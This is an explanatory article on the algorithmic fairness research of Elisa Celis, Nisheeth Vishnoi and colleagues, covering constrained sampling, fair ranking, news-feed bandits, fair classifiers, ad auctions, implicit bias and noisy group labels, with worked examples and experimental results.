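# Elisa Celis, Nisheeth Vishnoi and their research group on algorithmic fairness, from EPFL to Yale

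## 2016–2017: How the partnership began and what it set out to do

L. Elisa Celis and Nisheeth K. Vishnoi are computer scientists who have worked together on algorithmic fairness since 2016, first at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and then at Yale University. Algorithmic fairness is the study of how software that selects, ranks or judges people affects different social groups. Celis and Vishnoi keep an algorithm's usual goal and add limits on each group's share of the outcome. They first tried this on collections of images and later extended it to rankings and classifiers.

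Celis came to algorithmic fairness from the economics of the internet. After a degree in computer science and mathematics at Harvey Mudd College, Celis wrote a doctoral thesis on information-rich markets at the University of Washington. Academic Tree's *L. Elisa Celis, Ph.D* dates the thesis to 2012 and lists Anna Karlin as adviser. Celis then became worldwide head of crowdsourcing work at Xerox Research, according to O'Reilly's conference biography *Elisa Celis* (2018). The papers from those years deal with auctions, bargaining and the payment of online workers.

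Vishnoi trained as a theorist, earning a computer science degree at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay in 1999 and a doctorate in algorithms, combinatorics and optimisation at Georgia Tech in 2004, according to XPRIZE's *Nisheeth Vishnoi*. He worked at Microsoft Research and IBM Research before becoming an associate professor at EPFL, as IIT Bombay's *Prof. Nisheeth Vishnoi* records. He won early prizes for work on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers named him to its 2026 class of fellows, and its citation, quoted in Yale Alumni Magazine's *School of engineering and applied science*, includes "fairness in decision-making".

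The earliest joint paper by Celis and Vishnoi listed in *L. Elisa Celis*, her page in the computer science bibliography dblp, is *How to be Fair and Diverse?* (October 2016), written with Amit Deshpande and Tarun Kathuria. Celis and Vishnoi were both at EPFL by then, while Deshpande and Kathuria worked at Microsoft Research in India. Celis was still a senior research scientist at EPFL in May 2018. Vishnoi joined Yale's computer science faculty with tenure in the 2018–19 intake, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Faculty of arts and sciences* (2018). Celis became an assistant professor of statistics and data science there. A+ Alliance, a coalition for inclusive algorithms, lists both as co-founders of Yale's Computation and Society Initiative. According to their group's website, Controlling Bias, the group aims to reduce social bias in AI by building workable replacements for models already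 in use.

### Groups, objectives and limits

A sensitive, or protected, attribute is a property such as gender or race that defines the groups being compared. Group fairness concerns totals and rates for those groups, such as the share of selected images that show women or how often applicants of each race get a loan. A system can meet a group fairness standard and still treat a particular person badly.

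In *Fair and Diverse DPP-based Data Summarization*, Celis, Keswani and colleagues (2018) cite an earlier study of Google Images in which women made up 11% of the top 100 results for "CEO", although 27% of CEOs were women. The study also found, in experiments with people, that such skewed results can change viewers' beliefs about the world.

One way to repair the results is to change the objective, the number the algorithm maximises. A search engine could maximise relevance plus a bonus for gender balance, with a weight that determines how much the bonus counts. But the weight is hard to interpret, because the same setting might yield five women in ten results for one query and two in ten for another, depending on the relevance scores.

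The alternative is to keep the objective unchanged and restrict the allowed outcomes. The engine still maximises relevance, but only among sets of ten images with at least four women and at least four men. Anyone can read such a rule and check a result against it. The rule is also more rigid than a bonus, because the engine must meet both minimums even when a group has few suitable images and the results become less relevant.

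Celis and Vishnoi chose limits, and much of their later work consists of variations on one problem. Suppose that a collection falls into groups X₁ to Xₚ, and that an algorithm has to select a set S from it. The general form is:

maximise utility(S), subject to Lᵢ ≤ |S ∩ Xᵢ| ≤ Uᵢ for every group i.

Utility is the quantity the algorithm already maximised, such as relevance. The expression |S ∩ Xᵢ| is the number of selected items from group i, and Lᵢ and Uᵢ are the lower and upper limits on that number. The user supplies these limits, which are the fairness constraints.

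Celis and colleagues deliberately let the user set the limits, because people disagree about what a fair share is. If 270 of 1,000 images show women, proportional representation means 27 women in a summary of 100. This gives both groups the same one-in-ten chance of selection, a standard known as statistical parity. Equal representation means 50 women, and they mention the argument that this may be necessary to reverse the effects of past bias. The same algorithm can apply either standard, but it doesn't help the user choose the limits. It also assumes that every item has a correct group label.

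### Fair and diverse samples

The 2016 paper applies this idea to data summarization, the task of picking a small subset to represent a large collection. A good summary should be varied, and researchers already had well-tested methods for making it varied. Celis and colleagues asked whether a summary that is varied in the ordinary sense also includes a fair mix of people, and if not, whether one method could achieve both.

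They measured variety geometrically. Software describes each image with a list of numbers, its feature vector, which can be pictured as an arrow. Similar images have arrows that point in nearly the same direction. The geometric diversity of a set is the squared volume of the slanted box that has those arrows as its edges. For two arrows of length one, the box is a parallelogram, and its squared area is 1 when the arrows are at right angles, 0.75 at 60 degrees and about 0.03 at 10 degrees. For larger sets, a computer calculates the squared volume as a determinant, using the dot products of every pair of vectors.

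A determinantal point process, or DPP, is a way of choosing a set at random, with probability proportional to the set's squared volume. In the two-arrow example, the pair at right angles is about 33 times as likely to be chosen as the pair at 10 degrees. Choosing one image therefore lowers the chance of choosing others like it. When the size of the set is fixed at k, the process is called a k-DPP.

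Nothing in this procedure refers to gender or race. The paper's remedy, the P-DPP (P for partition), gives probability zero to every set that does not contain exactly the required number of items from each group, and keeps the same proportions among the remaining sets. In the general form above, the lower and upper limits coincide, and squared volume serves as the utility. The match is not exact, because the P-DPP draws sets at random, favoring those with larger volumes, instead of returning the largest. Celis and colleagues later strengthened the connection by proving that, among all the ways of sampling only permitted sets, the P-DPP departs least from the original k-DPP, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions.

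Kathuria and Deshpande (2016) had introduced the construction that July, a few months before the partnership began, in *On Sampling and Greedy MAP Inference of Constrained Determinantal Point Processes*. They used it for selections that must respect given labels. The October paper applied it to fairness and tested it.

A simpler method would be to run a separate k-DPP inside each group and pool the results. This also guarantees the right counts, but the two draws are independent, so the summary can include a picture of a man at a blackboard and a nearly identical picture of a woman at a blackboard. The P-DPP computes one volume for the whole set, which makes such pairs unlikely.

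### The image experiments

For the test, Celis and colleagues ran four Google image searches, "Scientist Male", "Scientist Female", "Painter Male" and "Painter Female", and kept the top 200 distinct images from each, using the search term as the label. They converted each image into a profile of 256 types of local visual pattern and measured the similarity of two images by the dot product of their profiles. They compared four ways of drawing a sample: uniformly at random, with the k-DPP, with a separate k-DPP for each group, and with the P-DPP. They ran every experiment 100 times.

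They scored each sample for geometric diversity and for fairness. The fairness index is highest when all groups have equal shares of the sample and lowest when one group fills it. The paper defines the index as Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread, but the best values it reports, 2 for two groups and 4 for four, instead fit the exponential of the entropy, which can be read as the effective number of groups. Both formulas rank the methods the same way on any one sample, though averages and significance tests could differ slightly.

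The first experiment drew samples of 20 to 100 from the 400 images of scientists, half of which came from each gender's search. The k-DPP, which selects for visual variety, produced significantly worse gender balance than random choice, even though the collection was perfectly balanced. The paper does not explain this result. The images in one half may have varied more by the k-DPP's measure, leading it to select from that half more often.

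The P-DPP was constrained to take half its sample from each gender, so its samples were perfectly balanced. The constraint did not significantly reduce variety, as the P-DPP's geometric diversity was comparable to that of the unconstrained k-DPP. The separate samplers achieved the same balance but significantly less diversity, which supports the concern about near-duplicates across groups. The 400 images of painters showed the same pattern.

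A second experiment used all 800 images and set limits only on gender, while the fairness index counted all four combinations of gender and profession. This imitates a case where the user does not know about one of the relevant attributes. No method reached the best possible score. The P-DPP came closest, and the separate samplers did worst, scoring below even random choice. Limiting gender with the P-DPP did no visible harm to the balance of professions in these images, but the method does not guarantee this result.

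The third experiment varied the gender balance of the collection itself. It kept all 400 images from the searches for women and only some of those from the searches for men, so that the men's share ranged from 10% to 50%. The sample size was 40, half from each gender. The P-DPP scored best on fairness, but the k-DPP was significantly more diverse, because at a share of 10% only about 44 images of men are left, and the P-DPP has to take 20 of them even if they look alike. Celis and colleagues expected the gap to shrink if the smaller group had more images, even at the same percentage.

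These results cover only one kind of image data. Fixing the gender counts reduced visual variety little or not at all when the collection was balanced, and somewhat when it was skewed. The measure of variety was based on local visual patterns, and no human viewers judged whether the summaries looked varied or fair. The paper also suggested that fairer samples might make better training data for other algorithms, but left that for later work.

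### The cost of sampling

Although the P-DPP is easy to define, it is hard to sample from. Drawing sets from the ordinary k-DPP and discarding those with the wrong counts can take impractically long, because permitted sets can be very rare. *On the Complexity of Constrained Determinantal Point Processes* (Celis, Deshpande and colleagues, 2016) worked out when an efficient method exists. The paper merges two preprints from the summer of 2016, the one by Kathuria and Deshpande and another by Vishnoi and Damian Straszak, who was then also at EPFL. The merged version dates from April 2017.

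Their positive result uses a polynomial in a variable z. Each possible set of images contributes its squared volume, multiplied by z once for every image of a woman in the set. The coefficient of z⁵ is therefore the total squared volume of all sets with exactly five women. For any given value of z, the whole sum equals a single determinant, so computing it doesn't require listing the sets. Evaluating the determinant at enough values of z gives all the coefficients. A second variable can track the size of the set in the same way. A standard argument then turns these totals into an exact sampler.

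The running time grows roughly as the size of the collection raised to a power that increases with the number of groups. This is feasible in principle for two genders. For many groups, Celis and colleagues proved that the exact problem is #P-hard, which places it among counting problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. They also gave evidence that even a good approximation may be infeasible to compute in general.

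The image experiments used a shortcut because the exact method was slow in practice. The shortcut starts from a permitted set and repeatedly tries swapping one image for another. It seems to work well on real data, but it fails on specially built examples and has no general guarantee. In 2018 Celis and colleagues replaced it with a faster sampler. This picks one image at a time from a group with places left, favouring images with long vectors, and then removes from every remaining vector the part that points in the direction just chosen. The work for each pick grows only in proportion to the size of the data. The selected set always has the right number of images from each group. Celis and colleagues also proved a bound on how far any set's probability can exceed its proper value, provided that each group is varied enough compared with the whole collection.

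## 2017–2019: Limits on groups in rankings, news feeds, classifiers and advertising

### Rankings

The image summaries of 2016 were unordered sets, so the method only had to control the total number of items from each group. Search results come in an order, and people pay most attention to the top. A page of ten results can include five women and still put all of them in the last five places. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, dealt with this by setting limits at every depth of the list. If Sₖ is the set of items in the top k places, the rule is:

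Lₖᵢ ≤ |Sₖ ∩ Xᵢ| ≤ Uₖᵢ for every group i and every k.

The algorithm again looks for the permitted outcome with the highest value, but an item's value now depends on its place as well as its score. Discounted cumulative gain, a common measure, multiplies the score of the item in place j by 1/log₂(1 + j), which gives weights of 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43 for the first four places.

Suppose three men score 10, 9 and 8, two women score 7 and 6, and the list has four places. The limits allow at most one man and one woman in the top two places, and at most two men and two women in the top four.

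| Place | Weight | Best ranking without limits | Best ranking with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Man, 10 | Man, 10 |
| 2 | 0.63 | Man, 9 | Woman, 7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | Man, 8 | Man, 9 |
| 4 | 0.43 | Woman, 7 | Woman, 6 |
| Total value (unrounded weights) | | 22.69 | 21.50 |

The limits reduce the ranking's value by about 5%. A simple greedy method finds the constrained ranking by filling the places from the top, each time with the highest-scoring item that breaks no limit. Here it puts the man with 10 first, skips the other two men because of the limit on the top two places, puts the woman with 7 second, and puts the man with 9 third.

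Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi proved that this method always finds the best permitted ranking if each item has only one attribute and only upper limits apply. The proof also requires that a better item gains at least as much from a higher place as a worse one does, which is true of discounted cumulative gain. The method's running time grows in proportion to the size of the input. They also gave a slower exact method for lower and upper limits together, which treats the ranking as a flow through a network.

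Ranking is much harder when items have several attributes. A photograph of a young Black woman counts towards limits on age, race and gender at once, so placing it can use up room under all three. When items can have three or more attributes, even deciding whether any valid ranking exists is NP-hard, which means computer scientists believe no fast method can solve every case.

For such cases, Celis and colleagues offered a fast approximation that handles only upper limits and needs a good supply of suitable items for every place. The resulting ranking may allow up to twice the limits, and when items have three attributes, it is guaranteed only one fifth of the best possible value. The researchers expected better results in practice, because the worst cases require valuable items with unusually many attributes, but they ran no experiments to check this.

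The limits protect groups but can disadvantage individuals. In the example, the man who scores 8 drops off the list while the woman who scores 6 gets a place. Celis and colleagues accepted this trade-off for documents and web pages, but warned that ranking people may need more thought.

Equal numbers also do not guarantee equal attention. If the weights in the example measure how much attention each place receives, the men in places 1 and 3 get 1.5 units and the women in places 2 and 4 get 1.06, or 29% less. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, put their constraints on this attention, which they call exposure. They describe six job applicants, three men with relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with scores of 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by score puts all the men first. Average relevance differs by only 0.03, but average exposure is 0.71 for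 the men and 0.39 for the women.

Singh and Joachims choose a probability for each item at each position and draw rankings at random to match, so that different searches can put different people first. This lets a user tie a group's exposure to its relevance, which limits on counts cannot do. But the guarantee holds only on average over many searches, whereas limits on the top k positions hold in every list.

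### News feeds

A news feed has to learn what each reader likes while choosing what to show. Computer scientists model this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. At each step the system picks one item, observes whether the reader clicks it, and learns nothing about the items it did not show.

Such a system tends to converge on one kind of content even when the reader's preference is slight. Suppose a reader clicks on 60% of conservative stories and 55% of liberal ones. If the system shows a conservative story with probability p, the expected click rate is 0.60p + 0.55(1 − p), which is highest when p = 1. As the system's estimates of the two rates become more precise, it moves towards showing only conservative stories.

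*An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization* (2018), by Celis, Vishnoi, Sayash Kapoor and Farnood Salehi, requires the total probability of showing something from a group to stay between a lower and an upper limit, for every reader and at every step. In the paper's example, neither Republican-leaning nor Democratic-leaning articles may exceed 75%, so a Republican reader gets at least 25% Democratic-leaning articles. The feed can still favour each reader's own side up to that limit, and it can choose freely among the articles within each group.

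Their faster algorithm keeps a running average of the clicks on each item. Most of the time it uses the permitted probabilities that would earn the most clicks if those averages were correct. Occasionally it uses a fixed fair mix instead, to keep gathering information about every item. They proved that its total shortfall in clicks compared with the best policy that obeys the limits grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

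The first test used artificial data, with two groups of four items each. It applied the 80% rule, a standard from discrimination cases that requires the lowest group's rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. Meeting the rule reduced revenue by less than 5%. A large loss was impossible in this set-up because the best item in the reader's less preferred group still earned 0.72 on average, against 0.82 for the best item overall. Even a fifty-fifty split would lower the average reward by only 0.05.

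A harsher second test used records from the YOW study, in which paid volunteers read and rated news for four weeks. After filtering, 21 readers and 3,403 articles in seven categories remained. Celis and colleagues assumed that readers get no value from categories they never read. Their algorithms did clearly better than a baseline that picked articles at random within the limits when those limits were moderate, but only a little better under the tightest limits. These were simulations built from past reading, so they can't show whether people would keep using a more balanced feed or change their opinions because of it.

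The final version, *Controlling Polarization in Personalization* (Celis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2019), added tests on liberal and conservative news articles and on MovieLens, a set of film ratings. It won the best technical paper award at FAT* 2019, the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

### Classifiers

A classifier makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan. Let η(x) be the probability that yes is the correct answer for a person with features x. Saying yes is wrong with probability 1 − η(x) and saying no is wrong with probability η(x), so the most accurate rule is to say yes whenever η(x) is above 0.5.

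Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, worked out how limits on groups change this rule. Lingxiao Huang and Vijay Keswani, both then at EPFL, wrote the paper with Celis and Vishnoi. Suppose that a lender has to raise the approval rate of group i. The method adds a reward to the objective, worth 2λᵢ times that rate. Changing one person in the group from no to yes increases the expected error by 1 − 2η(x) and earns a reward of 2λᵢ/Pr(Gᵢ), where Pr(Gᵢ) is the group's share of all applicants. The share appears because one approval raises the rate of a small group more than that of a large one. Yes is the better decision when the reward is larger than the added error, which rearranges to:

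η(x) > 0.5 − λᵢ/Pr(Gᵢ).

For a group that makes up 40% of applicants, λᵢ = 0.04 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4. A negative λᵢ raises it. If the classifier may not use the applicant's group, the formula adds up the shifts for all groups, weighting each by the probability that someone with the applicant's features belongs to that group.

Aditya Menon and Robert Williamson had already found a similar threshold for two fairness measures, but had not shown how to compute the best values of λ. Celis and colleagues proved that these values solve a convex optimization problem, where every local optimum is also a global one, so standard methods can find them efficiently.

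This works directly for statistical parity, because a group's approval rate is a simple sum over the people approved. Predictive parity requires positive decisions to be correct equally often for each group. That rate is the number of correct positive decisions divided by the number of all positive decisions, and any change to the classifier can alter both numbers. Comparing two groups means comparing two fractions, and multiplying them out leaves products of unknown quantities. The problem is then no longer convex in general, so a mixture of two acceptable classifiers may be unacceptable. Earlier methods either lost their guarantees or could not express the rule.

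Celis, Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each group with a fixed number instead of with another group. For example, "at least 70% of positive decisions are correct" means that the number of correct positive decisions minus 0.7 times the number of all positive decisions is at least zero. This is again a simple sum, so the shifted threshold applies.

Users often want a ratio rule, however, such as one requiring the lowest group's rate to be at least 0.8 times the highest. The algorithm handles such a rule by solving a series of subproblems, each with a fixed band. In each subproblem, it finds the most accurate classifier that keeps every group's rate inside the band, and it then returns the most accurate of these classifiers. For a required ratio τ and an error allowance ε, band j runs from (j − 1)ε to jε/τ, and the number of bands is τ/ε, rounded up. A ratio of 0.8 and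 an error allowance of 0.1 give eight bands, the first from 0 to 0.125, the second from 0.1 to 0.25, and the last from 0.7 to 1.

The bands cover every classifier that meets the ratio rule. If the required ratio is 0.8 and the lowest rate is 0.43, the highest can be at most 0.54, and both lie in the fifth band, from 0.4 to 0.625. But that band also includes rates of 0.4 and 0.625, whose ratio is only 0.64. A smaller error allowance reduces this slack but requires more subproblems. The experiments used an allowance of 0.01, which means 80 subproblems for a ratio of 0.8.

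The main experiment used the Adult dataset of 45,222 people to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Gender was the sensitive attribute. The table gives averages over five random splits of the data into training and test sets. Each of the two ratios divides the lower of the two genders' rates by the higher, so 1 means the rates are equal. The false discovery rate is the share of positive predictions that are wrong.

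| Constraint | Accuracy | Ratio of positive decision rates | Ratio of false discovery rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Positive decision rates | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| False discovery rates | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

Enforcing statistical parity lowered accuracy by six percentage points and made the false discovery rates much less equal. An earlier method by Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues reached a ratio of 0.83 for positive decisions with an accuracy of 0.79, so the new algorithm achieved more parity but lost more accuracy. The third row is weak evidence for the new treatment of predictive parity, since the unconstrained classifier was already almost as equal on that measure. With both constraints, accuracy fell below 50 percent.

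The German credit data, with about 1,000 people and gender again as the sensitive attribute, were a better test of predictive parity. The algorithm achieved a false discovery ratio of about 0.99, compared with about 0.85 for the best rival. On COMPAS, a set of criminal records and risk scores from the United States, the comparison was between Black and white defendants. There the new algorithm did worse, reaching about 0.80, compared with 0.98 for a rival that adjusts thresholds after training. Celis and colleagues attributed this to their simple statistical model, which fitted COMPAS badly. Their guarantee depends on that fit because the algorithm must estimate η(x) and the group rates before shifting any threshold.

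### Advertising

Online advertisements can reach a skewed audience even when the advertiser doesn't intend it. A clothing company that bids only for women makes women more expensive to reach, so a job advertisement open to everyone is shown to more men. In *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2019) limited the share of each advertiser's audience that comes from each group, and looked for the auction that earns the platform the most revenue within those limits. That auction adds a fixed amount to each advertiser's adjusted bid for each group, much as the classifier shifts its threshold. They tested it on Yahoo data from 2002 and 2003, in which 10,475 advertisers bid on 1,000 search keywords. The data did not record users' gender or race, so pairs of keywords with shared advertisers stood in for two types of user. Across 3,282 pairs with unbalanced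 results, requiring each advertiser to reach both types equally cost the platform less than 5% of its revenue. The cost could be different for real demographic groups, which the test did not include. An advertiser could also get around the limits by designing an advertisement that appeals to only one group.

### Who sets the limits

All four methods take the limits as given, which leaves open who decides what is fair. In practice, that may be the company that runs the system. In the ad auction, for instance, the platform sets the limits but loses revenue when they are strict, so it has a reason to choose loose ones.

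Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan showed that some common measures of fairness conflict whenever predictions are imperfect and the outcome being predicted is more common in one group than another, so it is necessary to choose among them. Suppose that 50 of 100 defendants in one group and 20 of 100 in another will reoffend, and that in each group a classifier identifies 80% of the reoffenders and 80% of its positive predictions are correct. It then flags 50 people in the first group, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrongly. The false alarm rate among people who will not reoffend is 10 out of 50, or 20%, in the first group and 4 out of 80, or 5%, in the second. Equalizing the false alarm rates would make at least one of the other two measures unequal.

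These results do not rule out satisfying both constraints in the Adult experiment. The same classifier could flag 20 people in each group and be right about 16 of them, which would satisfy both statistical and predictive parity, but it would miss 34 of the 50 reoffenders in the first group. So even compatible measures can reduce accuracy when imposed together. Celis and colleagues thought this kind of difficulty probably explained the accuracy of 0.44.

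The conflict between fairness measures supports the group's decision to let users set the limits, since any fixed definition would impose one side of that conflict on everyone. The classification paper also gives a formula for the accuracy lost under any given set of limits, and suggests using it to help select them. This makes the decision better informed, but users may still choose badly.

The group also tried letting readers, instead of the platform, choose the limits. *Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization* (2018) presented a prototype of a balanced news service, and *A dashboard for controlling polarization in personalization* describes a display that shows readers the political leaning of what they read and lets them set their own limits. This approach suits news better than lending or hiring, where the people who need protection are not the ones using the system.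 But a reader who wants one-sided news can presumably choose loose limits.

In *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles* (2024), Keswani and Celis contrast two legal principles. Anti-classification holds that decisions should not depend on attributes such as race or gender. Anti-subordination holds that policy should actively reduce the disadvantages society has imposed on some groups, even if this means taking those attributes into account. Keswani and Celis argue that many fairness algorithms follow anti-classification and share its failures in practice, and they recommend designing algorithms for anti-subordination instead.

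A separate loan threshold for each group is suspect under anti-classification, but anti-subordination can justify it when it helps a disadvantaged group. Anti-subordination also supports the argument for equal representation as a remedy for past bias. It does not determine the lower limit, so a legislature, a court or the system's operator would still have to choose a number, such as 40% or 50%.

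## 2019–2025: What the limits do when scores or group labels are wrong

The methods of 2017–2019 treated every score and group label as correct. Under that assumption, a limit can never raise utility, because it only rules out outcomes. At Yale, Celis and Vishnoi began to study what happens when scores or labels are wrong. If evaluators underrate one group, they pass over good candidates, and requiring a minimum share for that group can lead them to select those candidates. If group labels are wrong, an outcome can satisfy a limit according to the labels while large disparities remain between the true groups.

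### Biased scores

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020), in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, started from a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan, two of the researchers who had shown that fairness measures conflict. Implicit bias is the unconscious association of certain qualities with a social group. In the model, each candidate has a latent utility, which is their true value, and an observed utility, which is the evaluator's estimate of it. The two are equal for the favoured group. For the other group:

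observed utility = β × latent utility, with β between 0 and 1.

A β of 1 means no bias, and a β of 0.5 halves every score. Kleinberg and Raghavan used the model to study the Rooney Rule, a hiring policy that began with head coaches in American football. It requires at least one candidate from an underrepresented group on every shortlist. They worked out conditions under which the rule raises the total latent utility of the shortlist.

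Suppose that an employer has to choose four people from the two groups below, and that β is 0.5 for group B.

| Group | Latent utility | Observed utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 8, 6, 5 | 10, 8, 6, 5 |
| B | 9, 7, 4, 3 | 4.5, 3.5, 2, 1.5 |

If the employer selects by observed utility, it takes all four members of group A, whose latent utilities add up to 29. If at least two people must come from group B, it takes the two people from group A with latent utilities of 10 and 8 and the two from group B with latent utilities of 9 and 7. The observed total falls from 29 to 26, but the latent total rises from 29 to 34, the highest possible for any four people.

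The minimum works because halving every score in group B does not change the order within the group. The employer still knows who the best members of B are and is wrong only about how many to take. Celis and colleagues proved a general version of this for rankings. For any set of latent utilities, there are minimums for each depth of the list that lead a biased evaluator to a ranking with the highest possible latent utility, however strong the bias. The result also covers people who belong to several underrated groups. The model multiplies their latent utility by the β of each group. But the right minimums are the group counts in the ideal ranking, and the evaluator cannot see that ranking.

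To find usable limits, they assumed two separate groups whose latent utilities come from the same distribution. The ideal ranking then orders the groups like a random shuffle. If group B makes up a quarter of the candidates, it fills on average a quarter of the top places at any depth, and large deviations are unlikely. This suggests a rule that the evaluator can apply without knowing β: group B's share of the top k places must be at least its share of the candidates. For latent utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, they proved that the rule recovers almost all of the best possible latent utility when the list is long. The proof also requires each group to be large enough to fill the list alone and the position weights to fall gradually, as in discounted cumulative gain.

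The gain depends on the strength of the bias. In an example with two groups of 500 and an unordered shortlist of 100, a β of 0.5 leaves about 250 members of group A scoring above everyone in group B. The shortlist is then the top fifth of group A, whose average latent utility is about 0.90. Taking 50 people from each group instead selects the top tenth of both and raises the average to about 0.95. With a β of 0.9, the average is already about 0.94 without a minimum, so the rule adds little.

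### The test on entrance exams

Celis and colleagues tested the rule on the scores of 384,977 candidates, about a quarter of them women, in the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They fitted a distribution to each gender's scores, treated the scores as latent utilities, and simulated a biased employer ranking the best 100 of 1,000 applicants. With a β of 0.25 or 0.5, requiring a minimum share of women, up to their share of the applicants, raised latent utility, and the best minimum brought it close to that of the ideal ranking. Without bias, only very strict minimums lowered it much. The researchers added the bias themselves, so the test can't measure how strongly real employers underrate women.

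A second simulation, of admission to the institutes, assumed that the exam understates women's ability because girls in India have less access to schooling. The researchers scaled up the women's scores until both genders had the same average, and treated the result as latent utility. Ranking candidates by their original scores would give women about 10% of 10,000 places. Any minimum share for women between 11% and 19.4% raised the average latent utility of the students admitted, and 15% raised it most. Higher minimums did not help, although women made up about 25% of the candidates.

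The proportional rule probably failed here because the men's scores were more spread out than the women's, although the averages were equal. The standard deviation was about 52 points for the men's scores and about 42 for the women's, even after scaling, which left fewer women among the very highest scores. When latent utilities differ between groups in this way, a proportional minimum no longer matches the ideal ranking.

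The same simulation included a policy that the institutes adopted in 2018, which creates extra places so that women fill at least 14% of each programme without reducing the number of men. The policy lowered the average latent utility. A woman admitted to an extra place raises the average only if she is better than the average student, whereas under a minimum share she only has to be better than the weakest man, whom she replaces.

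In the employer's example, the benefit of the minimum depends on the assumption of equal distributions. If the latent utilities in group B were 4.5, 3.5, 2 and 1.5, the employer would see the same scores, but the same minimum would reduce the latent total from 29 to 26. The employer cannot distinguish the two cases from observed scores alone, so the argument that a limit improves the selection needs separate evidence of bias. A limit also cannot correct an evaluator who ranks the members of a group in the wrong order.

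A minimum may also reduce the bias itself. Celis, Hays and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias*, modelled a panel that repeatedly draws up shortlists, sees how good its choices were, and adjusts its bias. Without the rule, a biased panel with many candidates rarely picks anyone from the underrated group, so it learns at a rate roughly inversely proportional to the number of candidates. With the rule, the rate depends on the length of the shortlist instead. In an online experiment, 76 people picked 10 of 100 coloured tiles in each of 25 rounds, and the displayed scores of blue tiles were about a third too low. In the last 15 rounds, participants who had to pick at least one blue tile picked 4.0 on average, against 2.5 for the others, while an unbiased choice would average five. The total true value of the tiles picked under the rule was still about 2% lower.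 Participants had no existing prejudice about tile colour, so the result may not carry over to judgements about people.

### Wrong group labels

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi repeated their ranking test on researchers' citation counts, guessing each researcher's gender from the first name. They kept only names that belong to one gender more than 90% of the time, but some of the labels must still be wrong. Lenders and hospitals have the same problem when the law restricts the use of race or when their records leave it out.

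Such errors can hide extreme unfairness. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, gave an example in which a third of the people belong to group A and two thirds to group B, and each label has a one-in-three chance of being wrong. A classifier approves everyone in group B and nobody in group A. For 900 people, the expected numbers are:

| Label | Truly in A | Truly in B | Approved | Approval rate |
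|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 200 | 200 of 400 | 50% |
| B | 100 | 400 | 400 of 500 | 80% |

The ratio of the two approval rates is 0.625 when calculated from the labels, but the true ratio is 0. The label errors mix the groups, which makes their approval rates look more alike than they are. A classifier can therefore satisfy a constraint that uses the labels while rejecting everyone in one group.

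The remedy is to work backwards from the error rates. Let a and b be the unknown numbers of approvals in the true groups. Two thirds of a and one third of b carry the label A, and the rest carry the label B:

(2/3)a + (1/3)b = 200

(1/3)a + (2/3)b = 400

The only solution is a = 0 and b = 600. The same equations with 400 and 500 on the right give the true group sizes, 300 and 600, so the true approval rates are 0% and 100%. Celis and colleagues put these corrected rates into the fairness constraint. For more than two groups, the error rates form a matrix, and inverting it solves all the equations at once. Because the method corrects the top and bottom of each fraction separately, it also works for predictive parity.

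With real data, the corrected rates are only estimates. As the error rates approach 50%, the two equations become almost identical, so small random variations in the counts cause large changes in the solution. The researchers proved that, with enough data, the method very probably finds a classifier that fits the data at least as well as the best fair one and misses the required ratio by only a small margin. The proof assumes that each label is right more than half the time and that errors depend only on a person's true group. It also assumes that the best fair classifier gives enough positive decisions to every group.

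In the experiments, they switched 30% of the labels in one group and 10% in the other. The table gives the results for statistical parity on the Adult income data, averaged over 50 runs. Both constraints required a ratio of 0.9 between the groups' rates of positive decisions.

| Method | Accuracy, gender | Ratio, gender | Accuracy, race | Ratio, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
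| Constraint using wrong labels | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Corrected constraint | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

The correction brought the ratios much closer to the target without a further loss of accuracy. An earlier method by Alex Lamy and colleagues also reached 0.85 for gender, but its accuracy was only 0.67. But the results varied widely between runs, with reported standard errors of 0.15 for the corrected gender ratio and 0.24 for the uncorrected one. According to the paper, the ratios were measured on test data with noisy labels. Such labels tend to make groups look alike, so the true ratios may be lower.

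The correction reduced accuracy more on COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal records. For gender, it raised the ratio from 0.79 under the uncorrected constraint to 0.86, while accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.63. For race, with three groups, it raised the lowest group's rate from 0.86 to 0.91 of the highest group's, while accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.55. Without a constraint, the classifier had an accuracy of 0.67 in both cases.

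Users of the algorithm must also supply the error rates. Celis and colleagues suggest estimating them from a small sample with correct labels, or from census data that link surnames and addresses to race. The first option requires some of the missing information. To test the effect of a bad estimate, they set the true error rate at 30% and gave the algorithm lower figures. The ratio came closest to 0.9 with the correct figure, but still averaged about 0.8 with estimates below 15%.

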